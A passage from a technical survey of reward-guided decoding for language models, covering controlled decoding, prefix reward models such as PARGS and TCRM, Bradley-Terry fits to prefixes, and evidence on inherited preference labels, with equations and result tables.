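| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, $\beta = 100$ | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, $\beta = 300$ | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

DExperts steers generation with two auxiliary language models, one trained on toxic and one on non-toxic text. The lead over DExperts is large on both toxicity and fluency. The comparison with PPO is less reliable, because Perspective changes over time and Deng and Raffel took the PPO figures from an earlier paper. The values of $\beta$ are large because the scores span a narrow range. At $\beta = 100$, a difference of 0.01 between two candidates changes their relative probability by a factor of 2.7.

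On LLaMA 65B, the same scorer and $\beta$ of 100 lowered the toxic rate only from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is the two models' different vocabularies. GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens in different places, so the scorer can receive a prefix that ends where its training texts never did. They recommend using a small scorer from the same family as the language model.

Toxicity in 20 tokens is also fairly easy to predict. A word that makes a comment toxic usually does so at once, so a scorer based only on the text so far would already do well. The helpfulness of a whole answer depends much more on what comes later.

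### The expected reward under the base policy

Deng and Raffel trained on comments and reviews that people had written, so their scores forecast how people would finish a text. During generation, the base policy finishes it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, built this into the definition. Their value of a prefix is the average reward of the finished response when the base policy writes the rest:

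$$m(x, y^{1:i}) = \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y^{1:i})\; r(x, y^{1:i}c).$$

They then considered the choice of one token. The gain from a next-token distribution $\pi$ is the average value after the token minus the value before it, and the cost is its KL divergence from the base policy. The distribution that maximises the gain minus $1/\beta$ times the cost is

$$\pi(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\; e^{\beta\, m(x,\, y^{1:i-1}v)}.$$

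This is the token-level policy of the average reward. The derivation is the same as for the KL-regularised optimum, with single tokens in place of full responses.

Mudgal and colleagues learned $m$ in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, carries Yang and Klein's recipe over to rewards. The base policy writes a response $y$, the reward model scores it, and training moves the score of every prefix towards that reward:

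$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(m_\theta(x, y^{1:i}) - r(x, y)\big)^2.$$

Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the squared distance between the predicted and true values.

CD-Q relies on a relation between neighbouring values. The value of an unfinished prefix equals the average value after one more token from the base policy:

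$$m(x, y^{1:i}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i})\; m(x, y^{1:i}v).$$

Training uses the right-hand side, computed with the network's current scores, as a fixed target for the left-hand side. The reward model supplies the target only for finished responses. For prefix a, the target is the average of the scores of a1 and a2, which is 0 once both scores are correct.

Each CD-FUDGE target varies with all the text sampled after the prefix, so averaging out the noise takes many samples per prefix. CD-Q averages over the next token exactly, but it computes its targets from the network's current scores. The targets inherit any errors in those scores, and errors near the end of a response can spread back to the beginning. CD-Q uses the base policy's probabilities, so it can learn from text the base policy did not generate, but it needs access to those probabilities throughout training.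 CD-FUDGE needs only samples from the base policy, and Mudgal and colleagues used such samples to get its best performance.

### Guiding tokens and choosing blocks

Mudgal and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In token-wise sampling, the scorer returns values for every possible next token in one call, and the program adds them to the base policy's log-probabilities. Block-wise sampling, which Quamar and colleagues also used, compares $K$ alternative blocks of $M$ tokens and keeps the one with the highest prefix score. If the block is as long as the response, this is best-of-$N$ with $N = K$.

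In the experiments, the base model and the scorer both came from PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. The first reward was the logarithm of the response's length, which made success unambiguous. Token-wise guidance lengthened the responses more than DPO did at the same divergence from the base policy. Block-wise CD-Q did better still, and with six candidates per block it obtained about the same length and divergence as best-of-50.

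Helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, were harder to improve. Token-wise guidance with either loss did little better than the other methods. Block-wise selection did substantially better, though it did not match best-of-N. Mudgal and colleagues tested block lengths up to 32 tokens and found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence.

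This agrees with the earlier argument that noisy scores can rank passages well and single tokens badly. However, part of the disadvantage of short blocks may come from how the divergence was measured. For block-wise sampling, Mudgal and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the divergence, which adds $\log K - (K-1)/K$ for every block. When blocks are very short, many of the $K$ candidates are likely to be identical, and the true divergence is then well below the bound.

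The prefix scorers were noisy even on finished responses, where there was nothing left to predict. A perfect scorer would give a finished response the same score as the reward model used to train it. The reward model chose the preferred response in 70.9% of 1,500 test pairs, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the training data. The change of domain may also have contributed, since the scorers were trained on Reddit conversations and the test pairs came from HH-RLHF.

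The average of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their averages, which is not true of soft values. A developer can therefore combine two scorers that predict averages, or change the balance between them, without new training. Mudgal and colleagues used this to improve helpfulness while holding response length steady, though the win rate fell somewhat.

### Learning rewards and forecasts together

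Controlled decoding needs a reward model before training of the prefix scorer can start. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a single network for both jobs, directly on preference pairs. The method is temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the last token and adds two penalties for each response in the pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(r(x, y^{1:i}) - \text{sg}[r(x, y)]\big)^2,$$

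$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{i=2}^{n}\big(r(x, y^{1:i-1}) - \text{sg}[r(x, y^{1:i})]\big)^2.$$

The first penalty pulls every prefix score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the score one token later. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the bracketed number as fixed. Without it, training could also reduce the penalties by moving the final score towards the early ones, which would spoil the fit to the annotators' choices. In the second penalty, if both neighbouring scores could move, the best score for a prefix would also lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, instead of equalling the expected next one.

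Nikulkov notes that the penalties match the two standard ways of learning a value function in reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo learning uses the final outcome as the target, as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ does, while temporal-difference learning uses the next estimate, as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ does. CD-FUDGE also uses the final outcome and CD-Q the next estimate, but CD-Q averages over all possible next tokens, whereas $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ uses only the token that follows in the data. In theory, either penalty alone leads the prediction at each token to the average final score given the prefix.

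The main test used the Skywork preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs, with a tenth held out. Each model read the first half of both responses and had to predict which complete response the label favoured. Nikulkov trained two alternatives on the same data. TC-λ, which Lucas Maystre and colleagues developed for text classification in 2025, has a single penalty whose target blends the later scores, with weights that fade exponentially with distance. ImplicitPRM takes its scores from the probabilities of a fine-tuned language model, as in DPO. The table gives the accuracy at mid-response:

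| Base model | Ordinary reward model | TC-λ | ImplicitPRM | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | not reported | 78.3% | 88.9% |

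On partial responses, ordinary reward models were at or near chance, and TCRM improved on them at every size. On finished responses, TCRM's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary models', while ImplicitPRM's was 6 to 11 points lower. But ImplicitPRM was clearly better than TCRM at mid-response on three of the four smallest models, and small models are the natural choice for guidance that uses little compute.

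The near-chance results seem to conflict with the work of Sun and colleagues and of Quamar and colleagues, who found that ordinary reward models' partial and final scores were correlated. One possible reason is that Nikulkov compared prefix scores with preference labels, whereas the other two groups compared them with the same model's final scores. Another is the marker that ends a response. Nikulkov always trained the ordinary reward model on the score at that marker, but tested it on the score at an ordinary token in mid-sentence. A program that treats a partial response as a complete message may add the marker, which would make the text look more like the training data.

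How much the penalties help depends on the data. With Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on HH-RLHF, they raised accuracy at mid-response from 53.3% to 66.1%, with 72.5% on finished responses. Their weights also need careful tuning. When Nikulkov used only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ on the Skywork data, a weight of 0.03 gave 80.3% at mid-response and 92.0% at the end. Raising the weight to 0.1 lowered these to 66.8% and 88.3%. The main experiments combined the two penalties with small weights.

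Nikulkov also tested whether the scores are conditional expectations and found that they are only approximately so. If they were exact, the remaining error (final score minus prefix score) would be uncorrelated with the prefix score. The correlation was positive, which means that the prefix scores were too close to the average. When a prefix scored above average, the finished response tended to score even higher. Guidance with such scores would act like guidance with a smaller $\beta$.

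This evidence is somewhat less clear because Nikulkov reports the results separately for preferred and rejected responses, and an exact expectation guarantees zero correlation only when the two groups are pooled. The split also explains why early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. Even perfect forecasts would show this pattern, since the label that separates the groups contains information that the prefix does not.

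On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, a version of TCRM trained on mathematics reached an average F1 score of 44.9, against 43.2 for the best ImplicitPRM model and 78.3 for a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps. In PPO, using one frozen TCRM network as both the reward model and the value model reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model remained comparable. Nikulkov did not test TCRM for token-level decoding.

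### The average reward and the soft value

Suppose that one of these methods works perfectly and returns the exact average reward of every prefix. In the running example, the scores are 0 for a and 0.5 for b. With $\beta = 1$, the token-level policy starts with a with probability

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{0.5}} = 0.378,$$

while the optimum starts with a with probability 0.669. The second token again has the right probabilities given the first. The complete distributions are:

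| Response | Optimum | Average reward as the prefix score |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.657 | 0.371 |
| a2 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| b1 | 0.242 | 0.455 |
| b2 | 0.089 | 0.167 |

The resulting text has an average reward of 1.183, compared with 1.532 at the optimum and 1.330 in the earlier case where every unfinished prefix scored zero. In this example, guiding the first token with a perfect forecast of the reward is worse than not guiding it at all. Later work on scoring a prefix by its best possible completion includes another counterexample.

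The forecast is wrong because it is computed as if guidance stopped after the current token. If the base policy writes the second token after a, it picks 1 and 2 equally often, and the average reward is 0. But the guided policy picks 1 with probability 0.982, which raises the average reward to 1.928. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.603, and subtracting this from the average reward gives 1.325, the soft value of a. After b, the guided policy gets an average reward of 0.731 with a divergence of 0.111, and the difference is the soft value of 0.620. So the soft value, unlike the average reward under the base policy, includes what guidance can still achieve later, minus its penalty. Guidance helps much more after a because the rewards of its two continuations are much further apart.

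This is all consistent with the theorem of Mudgal and colleagues, which concerns the best choice of one token when the base policy generates everything after it. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the RLHF and DPO objective, which covers the whole response. Choosing each token this way does not generally produce the best sequence of tokens.

How much is lost depends on the spread of the rewards. For small $\beta$, the soft value is approximately

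$$V(x, y^{1:i}) \approx m(x, y^{1:i}) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}(x, y^{1:i}),$$

where Var is the variance of the reward over the base policy's continuations. The approximation is exact for every $\beta$ if the rewards are normally distributed. In the running example the variance is 4 after a and 0.25 after b. The formula predicts that the two prefixes have equal soft values at $\beta = 0.27$, close to the true figure of about 0.28. If the variance is the same after every candidate token, the extra term is a common constant that renormalisation removes, and the average reward gives the right policy. This may often be nearly true in a long response, where one word rarely changes the range of possible endings by much. It is least likely to hold at a real fork, for instance where a model either attempts a difficult proof or gives a safe but vague answer.

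FUDGE avoids the problem because it averages probabilities, whereas controlled decoding averages rewards and exponentiates the result. If a judge accepts each response with probability $e^{r-2}$, the best response, a1, is always accepted, and the four acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.018, 0.368 and 0.135. They average 0.509 after a and 0.252 after b, and weighting the first-token probabilities by these averages makes a the first token with probability 0.669, the exact value. The same method would work for any bounded reward if the scorer were trained to predict $e^{\beta r}$ instead of $r$. But the scorer would then work for only one value of $\beta$, and a few responses with high rewards would dominate the training targets, making the average hard to learn.

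Like the soft value, the average reward depends on who writes the continuation. Suppose a different base policy chooses 1 after a in 90% of cases. The four responses keep their rewards, but the average for a rises from 0 to 1.6 and its soft value from 1.325 to 1.897, so both scores now favour a. A scorer trained on one author's text is therefore, strictly speaking, wrong for another's. This affects reward-augmented decoding, whose scorer learned from human writing, and TCRM, whose penalties average over the responses in the preference dataset.

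The mismatch may be tolerable in practice. Mudgal and colleagues applied their CD-Q scorers to other PaLM 2 models without retraining and did about as well as best-of-N, both for length and for helpfulness and harmlessness. These tests used block-wise selection, which only requires ranking a few candidate passages correctly, whereas token-wise sampling would also depend on how much the scores differ.

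## Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to prefixes

Rashid and colleagues fit the Bradley-Terry model directly to prefixes, rather than training prefix scores to predict a final reward. Their method, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), trains a prefix reward model and then decodes by sampling from that model's token-level policy.

### One loss for each length

The training loss takes the first $i$ tokens of both responses in a pair and treats them as a comparison in their own right:

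$$\mathcal{L}_i(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{1:i}) - r(x,y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

There is one such loss for every length $i$. Annotators compare only complete responses, so training applies their preference to the prefixes too. Under this rule, called label inheritance, every prefix of the preferred response counts as preferred to the rejected response's prefix of the same length. In the running example, a preference for a1 over b2 also counts as a preference for a over b, and a preference for b1 over a2 counts as a preference for b over a. These labels contradict each other at length one, so the scores learned for a and b are a compromise between them.

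Rashid and colleagues concede that unfinished texts are hard for people to compare and that most datasets contain no such comparisons. They therefore offer a weaker reading of the labels, in which the "preferred" prefix is just the beginning of a response that won. Each label is then a noisy observation of the kind of text a prefix leads to, much like the labels Yang and Klein attached to the beginnings of formal and informal texts.

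Two responses often open with the same words. Identical prefixes get the same score whatever the network's weights are, so the loss stays at $\log 2 = 0.693$ and has no gradient. A pair therefore affects training only from the first token where its responses differ. If each pair in the running example is two independent draws from the four responses, half of the pairs share their first token. Those pairs contribute nothing to the comparison of a with b, but a preference for a1 over a2 still affects training at length two.

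Rashid and colleagues pad the shorter response to the length of the longer one. Suppose the preferred response has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 20. From length 21 to 29, the loss compares an unfinished preferred response with a complete rejected one followed by padding. Both responses are complete only at length 30.

Training on every prefix would take a lot of computation, since a pair of 40-token summaries yields up to 40 comparisons. For summarisation and dialogue, the reward model was DeBERTa-v3-large, a network whose state at each token also depends on the tokens after it, so the training program has to process each prefix separately. Rashid and colleagues therefore train on a random sample of prefixes. This reduces the number of comparisons at each length, but it does not change which scores minimise the losses if the model is flexible enough to minimise all of them at once.

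They tested several sample sizes on the summarisation task, starting from an existing reward model. The size in the table is relative to the number of full-response pairs, and a separate full-response reward model scored the summaries that GPT2-large produced under guidance:

| Size of the prefix dataset | Average reward | Standard error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.64 | 0.22 | 1 hour |
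| 1.5× | 2.32 | 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 2× | 2.36 | 0.20 | 2 hours |
| 3× | 2.23 | 0.20 | 3 hours |

The improvement from 1× to 1.5× is a little more than twice its standard error, if we treat the two samples as independent. The other three results are indistinguishable. Training time grew in proportion to the data, so the table doesn't show whether the 1× result is weak because of too few training steps or too few prefixes. Rashid and colleagues used 2× for summarisation, or 170,053 training examples, and 1.5× for their other datasets.

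In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) average the scores of all prefixes of each response and apply one loss to the difference between the two averages, instead of a separate loss for each length. This avoids assuming that every prefix of the winner beats its counterpart, but it doesn't determine the individual scores. In the running example, raising the score of a by 1 and lowering the scores of a1 and a2 by 1 changes neither average, so a milder form of the ambiguity that Rashid and colleagues found in full-response reward models remains. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a short look ahead, decoding with these scores still beat greedy decoding in 79.7% of comparisons. However, the reward model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training pairs. Considering more candidates at each step tended to lower the win rate, which Zhang and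 colleagues attribute to noise in the scores.

### What the scores mean with unlimited data

The main theoretical support for the training method is Lemma 2 of Rashid and colleagues. Let $u$ and $v$ be two prefixes of responses to the prompt $x$. With unlimited preference data, a sufficiently flexible reward model and inherited labels, the lemma states that

$$\sigma\big(r(x,u) - r(x,v)\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,\; y_1 \text{ begins with } u,\; y_2 \text{ begins with } v\big).$$

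The difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that a full response continuing the first prefix is preferred to one continuing the second.

To prove it for prefixes of equal length, look only at the pairs in the dataset in which one response begins with $u$ and the other with $v$. Let $q$ be the share of these pairs in which the response beginning with $u$ won, and write $d = r(x,u) - r(x,v)$. Because the prefixes inherit the labels, these pairs contribute an average loss of

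$$\ell(d) = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - q$, which increases with $d$, so the loss has a single minimum, where $\sigma(d) = q$. With unlimited data, $q$ is the probability on the right-hand side of the lemma. Rashid and colleagues make the same argument with the KL divergence between the true and predicted verdicts. The loss equals this divergence plus a constant, and they assume a flexible enough model can bring the divergence to zero.

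The probability $q$ hides an average. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model on full responses, then

$$q = \sum_{c,\,c'} D(c, c' \mid x, u, v)\; \sigma\big(r(x,uc) - r(x,vc')\big),$$

where $r$ on the right is the true reward of a full response and $D$ is the frequency with which the dataset pairs the continuations $c$ and $c'$. For the running example, suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent and uniform draws. Four combinations are then equally common among the pairs that set a against b:

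| Pair | Probability that the response beginning with a wins |
|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 0.731 |
| a1 and b2 | 0.881 |
| a2 and b1 | 0.047 |
| a2 and b2 | 0.119 |
| Average | 0.445 |

The log-odds of 0.445 are −0.222, so the trained model scores *a* slightly below *b*. The soft value of *a* is 0.705 higher than that of *b*. The average reward of *a* is 0.5 lower than that of *b*, which is the same order as the prefix scores but a larger gap.

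The gap shrinks because the logistic function flattens large differences. The response a2 trails b2 by 2 and b1 by 3, but the extra point of reward raises its chance of losing only from 0.881 to 0.953. When all the differences are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so the prefix scores differ by roughly the difference in average reward. When the differences are larger, the score is more like a count of wins and losses, and a disastrous continuation lowers it little more than a poor one does.

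The average is also over the continuations in the dataset, which may differ from the base policy's. If 90% of the dataset's responses beginning with a continued with 1, the probability of 0.445 would rise to 0.734 and a would score 1.01 higher than b, even with the same rewards and annotators. A prefix reward model, like the scorer in reward-augmented decoding, therefore depends on how the texts in its training data continue.

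### Scores that the loss cannot fix

The training does not fully support comparing prefixes of different lengths, although the lemma as stated allows it. Each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ compares prefixes of length $i$ with each other, so adding 10 to the scores of both a and b in the running example leaves every loss unchanged. In general, each length has its own free offset for each prompt.

The offset is harmless for decoding because all candidates for the next token have equal length, so it cancels. But the change in score from one token to the next does not reliably measure that token's contribution, and a program that compares candidates of different lengths could rank them incorrectly. Padding may make scores at some lengths comparable. If the network ignores the padding, a short finished response keeps the same score while the loss compares it with increasingly long prefixes of the other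 response. That score then serves as a common reference for those lengths, at least for prompts whose responses differ in length.

A more serious gap is the assumption that the divergence can reach zero. The proof finds the best score difference for each pair of prefixes separately, but the reward model assigns only one score to each prefix. So if $p$ scores higher than $q$ by some amount and $q$ scores higher than $s$ by another, $p$ must score higher than $s$ by the sum. The following counterexample, which comes from none of the papers, shows that the score differences implied by averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities need not add up this way.

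Let prefix $p$ lead to a response with reward 4 or −4, equally often. Prefix $q$ always leads to a reward of 0, and prefix $s$ always leads to −2. Continuations of $p$ and $q$ win equally often against each other, so the log-odds are 0. Continuations of $q$ beat those of $s$ with log-odds of 2. A single score per prefix would therefore have to give $p$ a lead of 2 over $s$. But $p$ beats $s$ with probability

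$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma(6) + \sigma(-2)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.998 + 0.119) = 0.558,$$

which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.23. No assignment of scores satisfies all three equations, however flexible the network is and however much data it has. The running example cannot reveal the problem because it has only two prefixes of length one.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a set of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry model if and only if each item can be assigned a positive strength so that the odds for each compared pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. Their result applies to items of any kind, including prefixes. In the counterexample, the odds are 1 for $p$ over $q$ and 7.39 for $q$ over $s$, so the odds for $p$ over $s$ would have to be 7.39, but they are 1.26.

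Pukdee and colleagues also show what training recovers when the condition fails. The loss leads to the scores whose predicted verdicts have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones, where each pair counts in proportion to how often the data contain it. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best compromise is:

| Comparison | True probability | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
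|---|---|---|
| $p$ over $q$ | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| $q$ over $s$ | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| $p$ over $s$ | 0.558 | 0.673 |

The fitted model prefers $q$ to $p$ because $q$ beats $s$ more reliably, even though $q$ and $p$ win equally often against each other and have the same average reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited, uniformly chosen comparisons ranks items by their average probability of winning against the others, known as the Borda count. The theorem allows for hidden context, which is anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper's main example is the annotator's identity, but the unseen rest of a response also meets the definition when the input is a prefix.

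*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the result for opponents drawn from any fixed distribution over responses, not just a uniform one. The opponents in the data can therefore change the ranking. For example, deleting every comparison that involves $s$ would make the scores of $p$ and $q$ equal.

This matters more in practice when the outcomes vary widely. If $p$ led to rewards of 1 or −1 instead of 4 or −4, its log-odds against $s$ would be 1.67, much closer to the required 2. Two candidate tokens at the same position in the middle of a long answer usually have similar ranges of outcomes, so inconsistencies between them are probably small. Nobody seems to have measured these inconsistencies in a real preference dataset.

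### When the fit is exact

There is one kind of dataset for which the lemma holds without a gap. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The score is then the logarithm of a ratio:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

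Cutting independent responses short leaves them independent, so the same formula holds for prefixes, with the probabilities of the prefixes in place of those of the full responses. Writing the numerator as a sum over continuations gives

$$e^{r(x,u)} = \frac{p_+(u \mid x)}{p_-(u \mid x)} = \sum_{c} p_-(c \mid x, u)\, e^{r(x,uc)}.$$

The right-hand side is the exponentiated reward averaged over continuations from $p_-$. The prefix score is therefore the soft value at $\beta = 1$, with the source of the rejected responses as the base policy. If the rejected responses come from the actual base policy, the Bradley-Terry loss on prefixes recovers the quantity used in guided decoding, apart from the free offsets.

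In the running example, this happens if the rejected responses are drawn uniformly and the preferred ones are drawn from the KL-regularised optimum. Response a1 still beats b1 in 73.1% of the pairs that contain both, and the other comparisons of full responses are also unchanged, but prefix a now leads b by 0.705 instead of trailing it by 0.222. Two datasets with the same preferences between full responses can therefore produce opposite rankings of the prefixes if they pair the responses differently.

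In most preference datasets, the chosen and rejected responses are not independent. In HH-RLHF, whether a response was rejected depended on the response it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five responses, which also makes the two dependent. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can enforce independence by using separate "good" and "bad" generators to write the two sides of each pair. But the score then measures how typical a text is of the good generator, not whether people prefer it.

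### How much data the comparisons need

The lemma also assumes unlimited data, and training on prefixes takes far more data than training on full responses. Pukdee and colleagues name two properties of a dataset that govern how efficiently a model learns from it: the margin, or how lopsided the judgments are, and the connectivity, or how well the comparisons link the items together.

Averaging over continuations tends to shrink the margin. In the running example, a comparison between the full responses a1 and b1 goes to a1 in 73.1% of cases, and about 15 verdicts are enough to put the observed share two standard errors from one half. A comparison between the prefixes a and b goes to a in 44.5% of cases, and reaching two standard errors takes about 320 verdicts.

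Connectivity is an even bigger problem, because guidance depends on comparing texts that differ only in their last token, and preference datasets almost never contain two responses to one prompt that agree for 99 tokens and differ at the hundredth. A particular prefix of 100 tokens usually occurs only once in the dataset. The scores that matter most for guidance therefore come almost entirely from generalisation across unrelated texts, which the lemma does not cover. The network still has an advantage over a full-response reward model because it was trained on texts that stop mid-sentence.

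### Evidence on inherited labels

If label inheritance were badly wrong, models trained on truncated responses should be poor judges. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Shallow Preference Signals*, though their interest was in where preference data carry their information, not in guided decoding. They cut both responses in every pair to a fixed percentage of their length, kept the original labels and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models from Gemma-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

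Three of the training sets were Skywork, UltraFeedback and a collection from the RLHFlow project, all of which consist largely of text from language models. The fourth was Stanford Human Preferences, in which people wrote the responses. The table gives the overall accuracy:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
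| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Models trained on the first half of each response did about as well as models trained on the whole response. With less than 40% of the response, accuracy usually fell but stayed above chance. The result on human-written text rules out the explanation that only language models put the decisive material first.

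Qi and colleagues read too much into the apparent improvements. The gain at 40% on Skywork is half a percentage point, and the truncated model's plain average over the four categories is slightly lower, at 75.2% against 75.9%. The larger gain on RLHFlow comes from a single category, Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% at the 50% cut. The other three categories changed by between −2.5 and +0.4 points. The jump in Reasoning looks more like an accident of a particular training run, or of that category, than a general benefit of shorter data.

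In a second test they trained separate reward models for four qualities that UltraFeedback rates: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. So inherited labels become unreliable near the beginning of a response. PARGS uses prefixes of all lengths, including these short ones.

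DPO provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on truncated Skywork data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard baseline on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-corrected win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% with the first half and 21.1% with the first quarter. DPO on full responses raised the win rate by only about 3.5 points, and each figure has a sampling error of around 1.5 points, so the results can hardly be used to distinguish the first half from full responses. They do suggest that the first quarter was too little.

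These experiments support label inheritance less directly than they seem to, because cutting by percentage preserves relative length. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, their first halves have 200 and 100, and a reward model can still favour the longer text. Nikulkov's accuracy on half-responses has the same limitation. PARGS compares prefixes with equal numbers of tokens, which removes this cue until the shorter response ends. Cutting both responses after the same number of tokens would therefore be a fairer test.

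### Quality, style and late errors

There are several reasons why the opening of a response can predict the annotator's preference, and not all of them help with guidance. Sometimes the opening is enough to decide the preference, as when a response begins by refusing a harmful request and the annotator was looking for a refusal. In the Skywork experiment, accuracy on RewardBench's Safety category fell only from 82.2% to 80.3% when the model was trained on just the first quarter of each response, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 59.8%. With UltraFeedback, accuracy fell more on Safety than on chat, so the pattern depends on the data.

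In other cases, the opening reveals who wrote the response. If a strong model wrote most of the preferred responses, a reward model can learn to recognise its habits within a sentence and predict the label without assessing the content. This may be happening with truthfulness, where a model trained on only the first fifth of each response reached 81% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full text, though most of the factual claims presumably come later. Accuracy on instruction following fell much further, from 91% to 74%.

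A preference model can rank responses by a recognisable style, but that style may be useless for choosing tokens. Suppose the strong model often begins with a short restatement of the question. Guiding the base policy towards that opening makes it restate the question too, but it then continues with its own knowledge and mistakes. The inherited labels reflect how the strong model's responses turned out after such an opening. Neither the loss nor Lemma 2 distinguishes an opening that causes a good response from one that merely accompanies it.

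Qi and colleagues share part of this worry. They found that, after DPO, a Llama-3-8B model's next-token probabilities differed most from the original model's in the first tokens, and much less later on. Using the DPO model for only the opening and the original model for the rest gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than mixing the two throughout. This is encouraging for guiding a frozen model, since a good opening seems to improve the rest of the response. But they warn that training on truncated data may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value, a result they call shallow alignment.

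An inherited label is most clearly false when the error comes late in the response. Nikulkov gives the example of a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and a rejected response that runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The seventh number should be 8, but label inheritance also marks the six correct numbers before it as rejected. If the preferred response is just the correct list, the two prefixes are identical up to the mistake and produce no gradient. If it opens with "Here are the first ten", the prefixes differ, and the loss lowers the score of a correct beginning.

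Enough data would correct this, since most responses that start with those six numbers go on to get the seventh right. For example, one opening to a solution of a mathematics problem might lead to a correct answer in 90% of cases and another in 60%. If annotators always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one and choose at random otherwise, the better opening wins 65% of the comparisons. The other 35% of the inherited labels are wrong, but the average still ranks the openings correctly. Late errors act as noise here, and they distort the model's estimates only if it has too few similar examples to average over.

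In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) later criticised their own assumption on these grounds. They observe that a preference dataset usually contains only one or a few complete responses for each prefix, so the learned score depends on which continuations the dataset includes and can favour a prefix that never leads to the best response. More data would not remove every such case. An opening that usually fails but sometimes produces the best response will lose most of its comparisons, and its low score will accurately reflect the labels.

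## Sampling from the prefix-trained model

PARGS generates text by sampling from the token-level policy defined by its prefix scores. The procedure is nearly the same as stochastic ARGS, except that the scores come from a reward model trained on prefixes.

### One decoding step

To choose each token, the decoding program does the following:

1. It runs the base policy on the prompt and the text so far, and keeps the $k$ most probable next tokens.
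2. It appends each candidate to the text and calls the prefix reward model once for each of the $k$ results.
3. It multiplies each score by $\beta$ and adds the candidate's log-probability under the base policy.
4. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates these sums and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. It draws one candidate at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text.

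One Reddit post in the experiments comes from a student who is wondering whether to take a third year of French. Suppose that the summary so far reads "I need advice on", that the base policy considers four next tokens possible, and that $k = 3$. The probabilities and scores here are invented:

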